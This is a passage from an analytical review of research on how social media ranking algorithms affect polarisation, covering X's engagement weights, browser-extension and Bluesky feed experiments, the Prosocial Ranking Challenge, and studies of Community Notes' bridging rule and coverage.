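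The questionnaire covered 19 values, such as tradition, security, caring for others and pleasure. A browser extension collected the posts and an AI model rated which of these values each expressed, so the researchers could calculate which values the ranker made more or less common. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that the accounts people followed generally matched their values, so the mismatch came from the ranking. X amplified posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

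The team then followed what participants did on X for 24 hours. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. Replies matched less well, and Democrats' replies clashed slightly with their values on average. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) overstates the finding when it summarises the study as showing that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because most engagement was friendly.

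Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but a rare reaction can dominate a score if its weight is high enough. In 2023, X published weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. If all of a user's other interactions were likes, then out of 100 interactions, the 6.8 replies would contribute 91.8 points and the 93.2 likes would contribute 46.6, so replies would account for about two thirds of the total. With weights like these, a few arguments can affect a user's feed more than dozens of posts the user enjoyed.

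Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a feedback loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and X then shows them more such posts. In an article republished by Stuff, three of the researchers call the weight on replies "the smoking gun". The evidence is weaker than that, because the study was observational and did not test the effect of changing the weight. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, which fits the loop, since the posts Democrats replied to were further from their own tastes. But the most popular posts on X also tended to match Republican values, so a ranker that favoured popular posts would show Democrats more that they disliked even if it did not use their replies.

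X's decision in July 2026 to give more weight to replies between acquaintances offers some support for the researchers' diagnosis. Bier, by then X's former head of product, said in August that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to attract attention, and that the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This is his estimate rather than an independent measurement.

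### Why a chronological feed is a poor test of constructive ranking

A chronological feed removes the preference for engaging posts without adding one for constructive posts. In the earlier example of a holiday photo, a post about a housing bill and a partisan insult, a chronological feed puts the insult first if it is the newest post, whereas a constructive ranker would put it last regardless of when it was posted. Results from chronological feeds therefore do not show that changing a ranker cannot reduce polarisation, though some readers of these studies conclude this. *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023), a commentary on the Meta experiments, concludes more narrowly that they show the limits of changing feeds to depolarise people.

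The chronological feed also changed several things at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility, which might lower hostility between the parties, but increased political and untrustworthy content, which might raise it. If these effects cancelled out, the total would be close to zero, and a ranker that reduced incivility without adding untrustworthy content could still lower hostility. The experiments measured only the combined effect, so they cannot show whether the separate effects cancelled out.

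A feed that shows Democrats and Republicans friendlier examples of each other might reduce their mutual dislike, even if engagement-based ranking contributed nothing to it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested such a feed with 1,256 X users over ten days. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did so on three platforms.

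The null results weaken one argument for constructive ranking, that engagement-based ranking is a major cause of affective polarisation and that removing it would quickly reduce polarisation. Supporters have better evidence for the more modest argument that engagement-based ranking shows people more anger than they want and that a different ranker could show them less.

### How ranking changes what authors write

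All these experiments changed what some people read while almost everyone else stayed on the usual feed, so they don't measure how ranking affects what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn which messages rankers reward, and that this gradually changes what is available to read. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review of social media research, attributes this to people's desire for attention and status.

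Nyhan's experiment changed too few feeds for an author to notice much or be persuaded to write differently. The treatment affected about 12,000 of the roughly 231 million people in the United States who used Facebook each month, or about one in 20,000. An author with 100,000 American followers would have had about five in the treated group, and could have lost the attention of only those five.

The omission can make the measured effect of a ranker too small. Suppose that authors who write for an engagement-based ranker make 20% of their posts hostile, and that the ranker promotes these until they fill 30% of the feed. People whom an experiment moves to a chronological feed see 20%, so the experiment measures a 10-point difference. Suppose also that if the whole platform had used a chronological feed for years, authors would have gained nothing from hostility and made only 12% of their posts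 hostile. The full difference would then be 18 points. The experiment would miss almost half of it because both groups read posts by authors who had adapted to the old ranker.

Short experiments miss changes in whom people follow. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the ranker shows them, so over time the ranker also shapes the chronological feed that researchers use as a baseline. Gauthier's experiment detected this effect within seven weeks.

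The argument about authors explains how small effects on individual readers could coexist with large effects on a society but does not show that the large effects exist. Clementson's article is a commentary, and the laboratory studies by Brady and colleagues measured what people said they intended to write.

To test this, a platform would have to change the ranker for a whole community or country and keep the old one in comparable communities. The change would have to last long enough for authors to notice which posts did well.

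## Field experiments that promoted or demoted particular content

Three experiments around the 2024 US presidential election tested rankers that use the content of posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) moved hostile political posts down or up in the feeds of X users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* compared five rankers on X, Facebook and Reddit. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Finkel and colleagues, 2026) built three feeds on Bluesky. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether constructive ranking makes political opponents dislike each other less. The first two suggest that it does, by a degree or two on a feeling thermometer.

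### Reordering a feed in the browser

Researchers, rather than X, Facebook or Reddit, ran the first two experiments by having participants install a browser extension, a small program that can change a web page before it appears. When a participant opened X, the extension intercepted the posts X had sent and passed their text to the researchers' server. The server scored the posts and returned them in a new order, and the participant saw them on the normal X website.

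In the Challenge, the extension fetched the first 50 posts on X or Reddit. Facebook releases posts only five at a time, so there the extension reordered the first 10 and then another 35. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them in their original order. The server returned every feed after exactly half a second, so slower loading could not explain a difference between groups. The team introduced the delay gradually over two weeks so that a sudden slowdown on X would not lead people to uninstall the extension.

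This method works only in a desktop browser, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. An extension can reorder only the posts the platform has already chosen, so reordering can't bring in a thoughtful post that X leaves out of its first 50. Researchers can partly overcome this limit by adding posts from elsewhere. Piccardi's team inserted posts that had appeared in other participants' feeds, and three of the Challenge's rankers drew on posts collected from lists of news outlets, politicians and other accounts.

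### Ten days on X with more or less hostility

Jia and colleagues found in the laboratory that downranking posts with antidemocratic attitudes reduced dislike of the other party. Piccardi and colleagues, including Jia, then tested this downranking on real feeds. A language model checked each political post for the eight attitudes used in the earlier study, and the researchers treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

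The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then changed the treatment groups' feeds for the next seven. One experiment, with 727 people, moved hostile posts far down the feed. The other, with 529 people, added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

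Before the change, 10.6% of the posts that participants saw were hostile, or about 17 a day. Downranking hostile posts cut exposure to them by 91%, and inserting them raised it by 23%. The table shows the effects relative to the control groups, on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
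| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

These figures come from the 2024 version of the study, which *Science* published in 2025. The effects on anger and sadness were probably brief, because the groups did not differ measurably in a survey after the experiment about how people had felt on social media over the past week. The change in warmth lasted at least until that survey, but nobody knows how much longer.

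The result is more convincing than a single comparison would be, because raising and lowering exposure moved feelings in opposite directions. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect held for supporters of both parties (Stanford University, 2025).

The estimates are imprecise. Both intervals for warmth after the experiment come close to zero, and the two effects are hard to reconcile. Downranking removed hostile posts equal to almost 10% of the feed, while the other treatment added posts equal to only about 2.4%, yet the two shifted warmth by similar amounts. Adding a few posts may change warmth as much as removing many, or the similarity may be a coincidence. The 2.1-degree gain is also less than half of the laboratory effect, which would be about 5 degrees.

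### Five rankers on three platforms

The Challenge ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people. About 2,700 kept the platforms' normal ranking, and the rest received one of five rankers:

- Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments by Jigsaw's bridging attributes.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same but subtracted Jigsaw's negative attributes.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the 20% most political posts in a feed with ones that challenged party stereotypes or the user's views.
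- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value.
- Add News inserted posts from reliable outlets, up to 15% of a user's daily posts.

The two bridging rankers changed feeds considerably. On X, they moved the average post about 15 places in a batch of 50.

The team measured affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer and questions about how comfortable people were having friends in each party. Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, this put the average user of a new ranker at about the 49th percentile of the control group instead of the 50th.

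On the thermometer alone, the average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from about 40. This change is significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% confidence interval from a narrowing of 3.0 degrees to a widening of 0.1. People rated the other party slightly more warmly and their own slightly more coolly, by similar amounts, and neither change is significant by itself. Part of the narrowing may therefore reflect cooler feelings toward people's own party rather than more trust in the other.

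The table shows the results for each ranker in standard deviations. A dagger marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | User experience |
|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
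| All five pooled | −0.027† | −0.038† |

Only two of the five rankers had a significant effect on polarisation, but the other three may also have affected it. The 95% confidence interval for Diverse Approval runs from about −0.046 to +0.024, so its true effect could be zero or as large as that of Add News. The effects of the two bridging rankers are also statistically indistinguishable. The estimates are weak evidence that demoting outrage adds to the effect of promoting reasoning and compassion, which would fit the results of Jia and of Piccardi.

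Diverse Approval is the ranker closest to the original idea of bridging, so its weak result is disappointing for supporters of bridging. However, it relied on a language model's predictions, and the Challenge did not test a feed based on real approval from people who usually disagree.

Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarisation but also harmed user experience the most. The team asked people whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something bad for the world or had an experience that affected them negatively. Answers were worse under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that users did not follow, and bad news or a challenge to one's views can be unpleasant to read. The ranker that combined bridging with downranking had the best results, reducing polarisation with no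 measurable harm to user experience.

The rankers had no significant overall effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not improve news knowledge. Among participants who were not Democrats, the rankers lowered knowledge scores by 0.15 standard deviations, while Democrats' scores barely changed. The researchers compared many subgroups and outcomes, so this difference may be due to chance, but it deserves another test.

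They also report a small rise in general trust, a secondary outcome. The survey question ran from 0 ("most people can be trusted") to 100 ("you can't be too careful"), so the positive estimate means more trust only if the team reversed the scale before analysis.

### Dropouts and multiple outcomes

The Challenge approached more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. The registered plan, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), had allowed for as many as 12,000 at that stage. In the main sample, 53% answered at least one of the two follow-up surveys. The polarisation result is therefore based on attitude changes among about 5,000 people, fewer than the total usually used to describe the experiment.

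Dropouts bias an experiment if different kinds of people leave the treatment and control groups. If a new ranker drives away its most partisan users, while the control group loses the same number of people out of boredom, the treatment group will look less polarised even if nobody has changed their mind. In the Challenge, follow-up rates were almost identical, at 53.4% in the control group and 53.7% in the treatment groups. The researchers also used education, party, initial polarisation and other traits to predict who would answer, and the prediction worked equally well in both groups. These checks make serious bias less likely, but they cannot detect differences in unmeasured traits.

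Dropouts also limit how far the result applies, because the people who remained had tolerated a slower website and a changed feed for months. Sixty-two percent of the sample were Democrats or leaned towards the party.

The Challenge team registered ten primary outcomes in advance, so some could be significant by chance. If the rankers affected none of them, and the outcomes were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the probability of three or more would be about 1%. Three outcomes were significant (polarisation, user experience and time on the platforms), so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

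Chance could still explain one of the results. If the rankers did nothing, a result as large as the pooled polarisation effect would occur about 2% of the time. A strict correction for ten outcomes would require less than 0.5%, a standard that the harm to user experience meets but the polarisation result does not. The correction is arguably too harsh for polarisation, which four of the five rankers set out to reduce, but the evidence that these rankers made social media slightly less pleasant is stronger than the evidence that they reduced partisan dislike.

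The pooled estimate barely changes if the sample includes everyone who kept the extension for two days, or only those who kept it for two weeks. If the analysis excludes everyone who had used X on their computer in the two weeks before treatment, the estimate drops from 0.027 to 0.015 and is no longer significant. A smaller sample makes significance harder to reach, but the lower estimate may also mean that X users account for much of the effect.

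### Exposure and social norms on Bluesky

Brady and colleagues ran their experiment on Bluesky, which lets anyone create a feed, so they did not need a browser extension. They enrolled 2,000 active users for eight weeks around the election and randomly assigned each to a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed or a feed they called "diversified extremity". Of the 1,834 people who logged in to their assigned feed, 1,475 completed the study, and dropout did not differ significantly between the feeds.

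The diversified feed began with popular posts and adjusted the ranking of the political ones. It lowered toxic posts and posts by people who had already posted more than five times that day, and it raised constructive posts. The adjustments in the pilot were mild. The team multiplied the natural logarithm of a post's likes by a number between 0.965, for a purely toxic post, and 1.02, for a purely constructive one. A purely constructive post with 700 likes (1.02 × 6.55 = 6.68) would therefore rank just above a purely toxic post with 1,000 likes (0.965 × 6.91 = 6.67), but one with 600 likes would rank below it. These adjustments cut the toxic share of the pilot's top 250 posts from 4.3% to 2.8%.

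In the full experiment, the engagement-based feed showed participants more posts that were toxic, moralising, emotional or about political groups than the chronological feed did. The diversified feed also showed more of these posts than the chronological feed, but the increase was smaller. Toxicity came mainly from accounts that participants did not follow. At its peak, 15.8% of posts from these accounts were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from accounts they followed.

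The diversified feed also contained slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement-based feed, even though it gave them a bonus. Brady and colleagues found two likely reasons. First, the engagement-based feed promoted moral outrage, and about a tenth of the posts that the software classed as constructive also expressed it, typically by adding an indignant sentence to a reasoned argument. Second, people who post very often write more constructive posts on average, as well as more toxic ones, so limiting their reach removed some of both. A ranker that combines several goals can therefore work against one of them.

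Changing what people saw did not change their beliefs about others as the team had predicted. In Brady's laboratory studies, engagement-based ranking had made people overestimate how common hostile posts were. On Bluesky, before the election, users of the engagement-based feed put the frequency of toxic political posts 3.8 percentage points lower than users of the chronological feed did. They also thought other people found such posts less acceptable, by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale. Only the difference in perceived acceptability persisted after the election.

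The diversified feed had no measurable effect on how common people thought toxic posts were, compared with the engagement-based feed. Before the election, its users thought others found such posts slightly more acceptable, by 3.4 points. The effects on estimated frequency may have been weak partly because people's estimates were so inaccurate to begin with. Chronological-feed users overestimated the share of toxic posts by about 33 percentage points, and a feed with slightly fewer such posts could do little to correct that error.

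The experiment provides little evidence about partisan animosity. Animosity was a main outcome in the original plan, but a referee in Brady's peer review file pointed out that the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.10 standard deviations or more, while effects in earlier field experiments had been much smaller. The team then made animosity an exploratory outcome. Even a study with a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 would have only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect of 0.03, roughly the size of the effect in the Challenge, so a null result on Bluesky would not contradict the Challenge. The feeds had no significant effect on how extreme people's views were on issues such as abortion, immigration and gun control, and nearly all the estimated differences were below 1 point on a 100-point scale.

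### How large the effects are

Two other works provide a comparison for these numbers. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports an experiment that asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side. It resembles Add News, except that users added the outlets themselves. *Why depolarization is hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) is a meta-analysis of many attempts to reduce partisan dislike, most of which used a single session. The table uses the figures that *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* gives for both works.

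| Evidence | What people experienced | Reduction in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood | Mostly single sessions designed to reduce dislike | 5.4 on average |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Seven days with fewer hostile posts | 2.1 |
| The Challenge | Three to four months with one of five rankers | 1.5 |
| Levy | Subscriptions to news outlets from the other side | 1.0 |

The feed experiments had smaller effects than the typical single session. However, people in a single session pay attention to material designed to change their feelings, and the meta-analysis raised doubts about whether such effects last and the methods can reach many people. A platform, by contrast, can apply a ranker to all its users and leave it on. The Challenge's researchers argue that their results would last because people usually adjust to a new ranker within about three months. That is reasonable,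 but they pooled a survey from just before the election with one from January, so their estimate does not show whether the effect was growing or fading.

The figures from Piccardi's experiment and the Challenge also measure different things. Piccardi's 2.1 degrees is a rise in warmth towards the other party, while the Challenge's 1.5 degrees is a narrowing of the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, which includes cooler feelings towards their own. If half of the narrowing came from warmer feelings towards the other party, as the results for the wider polarisation measure suggest, that warmth rose by only about 0.7 degrees.

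The Challenge's pooled effect was 0.027 standard deviations. This is close to Levy's effect, which a referee in Brady's peer review file put at 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations in a sample of 17,635 people. It is also consistent with Nyhan's null result on Facebook, because that experiment could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Ranking may well have effects that even an experiment with more than 20,000 people can miss.

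Both teams also compare their results with the long-term rise in American polarisation. The Challenge puts this rise at about 0.6 degrees a year, so a narrowing of 1.5 degrees would undo two and a half years of it. That sounds more impressive than a move of one percentile, but it is the same small change. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that polarisation grows slowly, so a small effect could matter if it lasted and reached everyone.

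### What the rankers cost in engagement

Piccardi's experiment found no significant change in sessions, time on X, likes or reposts. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. The experiment was too small to distinguish these drops, of 16% in likes and 38% in reposts, from chance, so the lack of a significant change gives platforms little reassurance. People who saw more hostile posts liked and reposted at higher rates than the control group.

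The Challenge offers better evidence because it recorded activity every day for months. The table shows the change in active minutes per day, and a dagger marks results significant at the 5% level. For comparison, participants spent about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in their desktop browsers.

| Ranker | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
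| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |

On X, four of the five alternative rankers had positive estimated effects on time spent, two of them significant. This suggests that X's own ranker doesn't maximise time spent, and that X may be able to make its feed less hostile without losing users' time. On Facebook, the same four rankers reduced time spent by roughly 5% to 8%, a serious loss for a company that sells advertising. The fifth, Diverse Approval, barely changed time spent on Facebook and Reddit but cut it by about a sixth on X.

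The paper's headline figures for time spent need correcting. It reports that the five rankers together added 0.32 minutes a day on X and removed 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but the supplementary tables give almost identical figures for the two bridging rankers alone. A simple average of all five is closer to zero, at +0.13 on X, −0.29 on Facebook and −0.12 on Reddit.

The statistical model may explain this. It compares people who enrolled on the same date and are equally far into the experiment on the same day. The control group's time in the experiment was counted from September, when the two bridging rankers started. The other three rankers started in October, so their users may have had no matching controls and contributed nothing to the pooled figure. The polarisation estimate comes from a different model and does match the average of the five rankers.

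None of these measurements captures the full cost to a platform. The extension did not record phone use, so someone bored by the desktop feed could have opened the app instead. Time spent on a platform is also only a rough guide to revenue.

The Bluesky study is weaker evidence on this point. Brady argues in MediaCat's *Study* that the trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping engagement "may be overstated", and participants' weekly logins did not differ between the feeds. But the instructions told participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so people who would have stopped using a dull feed had a reason to return. University accounts of the study differ in emphasis. Northwestern University says the redesign did not hurt users' overall experience, while Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) suggests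 a "more-enjoyable" one is possible.

### Would adoption by a whole platform do more?

The Challenge's researchers expect the effect would be larger if a platform changed its ranker for everyone, because the change would then reach people's phones, influence what their friends share, and give authors a reason to write differently.

The argument about phones has the most support. The Challenge measured 8 or 9 minutes of use a day on its three platforms, while about half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. People may overestimate their use, and some of that time went to other platforms, but the extension probably changed only a small part of what they saw. If it reached a third of their use and the effect grew in proportion to exposure, full coverage would reduce polarisation by 0.08 standard deviations and narrow the gap by 4.5 degrees.

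However, it is generous to assume that the effect grows in proportion to exposure. Piccardi's participants spent about 44 minutes a day on X, roughly five times as long as the Challenge's participants spent on all three platforms, but the effect was not five times as large. This comparison is rough because the treatments differed in length, and Piccardi's lasted only a week. Within Piccardi's study, a large cut in hostile posts also had no more effect than a small increase.

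The argument is that people who become less hostile share fewer hostile posts, which makes their friends less hostile too. The size of this added effect depends on how strongly the change passes from one person to the next. If each round of influence is half as large as the one before, the total effect is twice the original (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), but if each round is a tenth as large, the total is only about 1.11 times the original. None of the three experiments measured how large each round is relative to the one before.

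Authors could make the biggest difference, but the Challenge also could not test how they would respond, because it changed the feeds of fewer than 7,000 people.

Full adoption could also weaken the effect. Most of Piccardi's participants noticed no change. But if a platform announced a ranker meant to change how people feel about their opponents, it would attract attention, and some users would resent it or leave.

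## What happened when Community Notes required agreement across divides

Community Notes is the largest bridging system that outsiders can study, because X publishes the notes and ratings. It chooses which notes appear under posts but does not order the main feed. The data show how often notes win approval across a divide, and what happens to a post when its note does. The evidence about polarisation is weaker because researchers have mostly measured ratings, sharing and coverage rather than readers' feelings about the other party.

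### Contributors before and after the change

At the end of February 2022, X replaced its 84% majority rule with the bridging formula. Bertani and colleagues compared English-language notes from the eight months before the change with notes from the seven months after it. After filtering, they had 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors, counting anyone active in both periods twice. They fitted the bridging model to each period and found that raters and notes formed less distinct camps after the change. Raters' average leniency and the notes' average helpfulness did not change significantly.

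The researchers then mapped who rated whose notes. A tie between two contributors is positive if one mostly rated the other's notes as helpful, and negative if the ratings were mostly unfavourable. "Alignment" measures how neatly these ties divide people into two camps. A computer looks for the division with the fewest misfits (negative ties within a camp or positive ties between camps). It then repeats the search after randomly shuffling which ties are positive and which are negative. If the shuffled networks had 1,000 misfits on average and the real one had 260, alignment would be 1 − 260/1,000, or 0.740.

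After the change, the alignment fell to 0.649, which would mean 351 misfits instead of the earlier 260. The share of negative ties rose from 0.320 to 0.390. Contributors criticised each other's notes more often, but the criticism followed the two camps less closely. Bertani and colleagues suggest that newcomers may explain the extra criticism. People earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual outcome, and spotting one flaw in a bad note takes less work than checking every source in a good one.

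This comparison cannot prove that the bridging formula caused the changes, because every contributor got the new rule at once and there was no control group. X also announced the rule together with an expansion of the programme, and the number of people submitting ratings rose from 6,155 to 12,813. Newcomers cannot account for the whole result, because alignment fell even further, to 0.620, when the researchers included only people who had also been active before the change.

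That check does not account for changes in the news. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine four days before the switch, and notes about Ukraine split raters less along the main political axis than notes about elections or COVID do. A shift in topics could have made contributors look less divided even if the rule had stayed the same, and Bertani and colleagues did not analyse topics. However, X showed contributors a banner explaining that majorities no longer decided the outcome. This gave them a reason to rate differently, which supports the view that the switch caused the change.

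The evidence on quality is inconclusive. Ten outside evaluators judged each of 160 notes, half from each period, on a scale from −100 (all found it unhelpful) to 100 (all found it helpful). The average rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.155). The researchers also drew the notes at random, whether or not X had displayed them, so the test compares what contributors wrote and cannot show whether the new rule chose better among their notes.

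### What a displayed note does to a post

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023. Contributors had proposed notes for all of them, and X displayed a note on 6,757. The researchers compared each of these 6,757 posts with a weighted combination of posts whose notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the combination matched the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts over time until the note appeared. The difference between the two afterwards is the note's estimated effect.

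Over the next 48 hours, noted posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts than expected, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were much smaller (11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views) because about three quarters of the reposts had happened before the note appeared. The table divides the posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear. The second column is calculated from the other two.

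| Time from post to note | Share of reposts still to come | Reduction in those reposts | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 50% | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 28% | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 11% | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 2% | 6.2% | 0.1% |

The posts that waited longest for a note gained 13.6% more views and 27.0% more replies than expected after it appeared, so a very late note may draw attention to a post that people had forgotten.

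Notes also cut further reposts of right-leaning posts by 55.1% and of left-leaning posts by 41.8%. Slaughter and colleagues had expected a larger effect on left-leaning posts, since earlier research found that Republicans were less likely to rate notes as helpful. This modestly suggests that notes approved by both camps can influence an audience inclined to distrust them.

Later estimates of the notes' effects vary. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system at X, cite research by Yuwei Chuai and others in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that authors deleted them. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues say researchers agree only weakly, particularly about the early stage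 of a post's spread and about posts from influential users.

None of these estimates isolates the effect of the bridging rule. They compare posts with a displayed note to posts without one, and notes chosen by majority vote might have reduced sharing just as much. A drop in reposts also doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people believe the post, because some may still agree with it but no longer want to endorse it in public.

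### Few notes, and late ones

Most notes never appear. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined the 1.88 million notes that contributors had written by March 2025. Of the notes that called a post misleading, X displayed 11.97%. Raters rejected another 2.81%, and the remaining 85.22% never received a verdict.

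Other counts differ because they divide by different totals. Truong and colleagues cite figures in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), which covers the program's first four years. In that period, X displayed 8.3% of all notes, but 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note had one displayed. In the June 2026 data that Andreou and Sirivianos used, which leave out notes with fewer than five ratings, X displayed 10.85% of notes.

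Part of the shortage arises before the bridging rule applies, because nobody writes a note for some posts. X lets users request notes, and alerts experienced contributors once a post has enough requests. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 98,685 English-language posts with at least five requests, of which 53.6% received a proposed note. Political posts were less likely than others to receive one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 17.1% of posts with at least five requests ended up with a displayed note.

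Delay has the same two causes. Mohammadi and colleagues found that notes were displayed an average of 26 hours after the post. Very slow notes pull that average up, and the median in early 2025 was 15 hours and 17 minutes. Half of the displayed notes passed within 4 hours and 47 minutes of being written, which suggests that much of the wait came before anyone had proposed a note. In July 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced that X would send users direct messages about updates to notes. These messages might reach some people who saw a post before its note appeared, although Hutchinson (2026) points out in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* that X already appeared to be sending them.

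Ratings are also unevenly spread. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 10% of raters cast 61.5% of all ratings, so a small group strongly influences the model's axis. Notes in Greek script received a median of 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes, and X displayed 7.76% of the Greek notes. After the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, slightly above the global rate. Of the ten language groups they compared, only Hindi stayed below the global rate after this adjustment. For most small languages, recruiting raters would therefore help more than lowering the threshold.

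### Posts that divide people most

If notes need agreement to be displayed, fewer will appear where agreement is rare. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured this around four elections, from one month before each vote to one week after it. The table shows the percentage of notes that X displayed.

| Election | Notes about the election | All notes in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
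| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The rate was 39% for notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. Notes appeared far less often on posts by prominent political accounts. Where contributors had proposed a note, X had displayed one on 3% of Elon Musk's posts and on fewer than 0.1% of posts by Kamala Harris's campaign.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call this "under-moderation", but their data show only that raters disagreed. Some notes may have been wrong, or may have been responses to opinions instead of corrections of facts, and the bridging rule exists partly to block notes like that. Other evidence suggests that some accurate notes aren't displayed either. Truong and colleagues cite a study of misleading posts for which contributors had written accurate notes, and 74% of those posts never displayed one.

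In June 2026 a rumour spread on X that the Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a batch of ballots. The claim was demonstrably false, and contributors proposed fifty notes to correct it. According to DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, none appeared, because raters could not agree even on verifiable facts. If raters in one camp reject a correct note about the count because they believe the election was rigged, the model treats the note as partisan.

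Citing a professional fact-check seems to help a note win agreement from raters on both sides. In the United States, X displayed 21.3% of notes that cited a fact-checking organisation. The rate was 26.9% for authors on the right and 17.6% for those on the left, as inferred from their ratings. Only 3.5% of proposed notes worldwide cited such a source. Contributors may cite fact-checks mainly for clear-cut falsehoods, so the citation itself may not be what persuades raters.

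Among US posts with proposed notes, 12.9% of those by right-leaning users had a displayed note, compared with 8.3% of those by left-leaning users. This gap doesn't prove bias against the right, because right-leaning users may post more misleading claims, or left-leaning users may more often delete a post once a note appears, which would remove it from the data. By the time the researchers collected the posts, users had deleted 33.4% of those with displayed notes and 15.1% of the others.

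### A second divide

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the bridging model needs more than its single axis, which in the United States closely matches the left-right divide. They refitted the model with two axes to 212.9 million ratings. The second axis cut the typical error by a further 6%, from 0.309 to 0.290, in the prediction test that had confirmed the first. A third axis cut it by only 0.3%.

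They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies, established news outlets and official statistics. Notes about COVID vaccines and the war in Ukraine are furthest from the center of this axis. Notes about immigration, the topic that most divides left from right among those they examined, are near the center.

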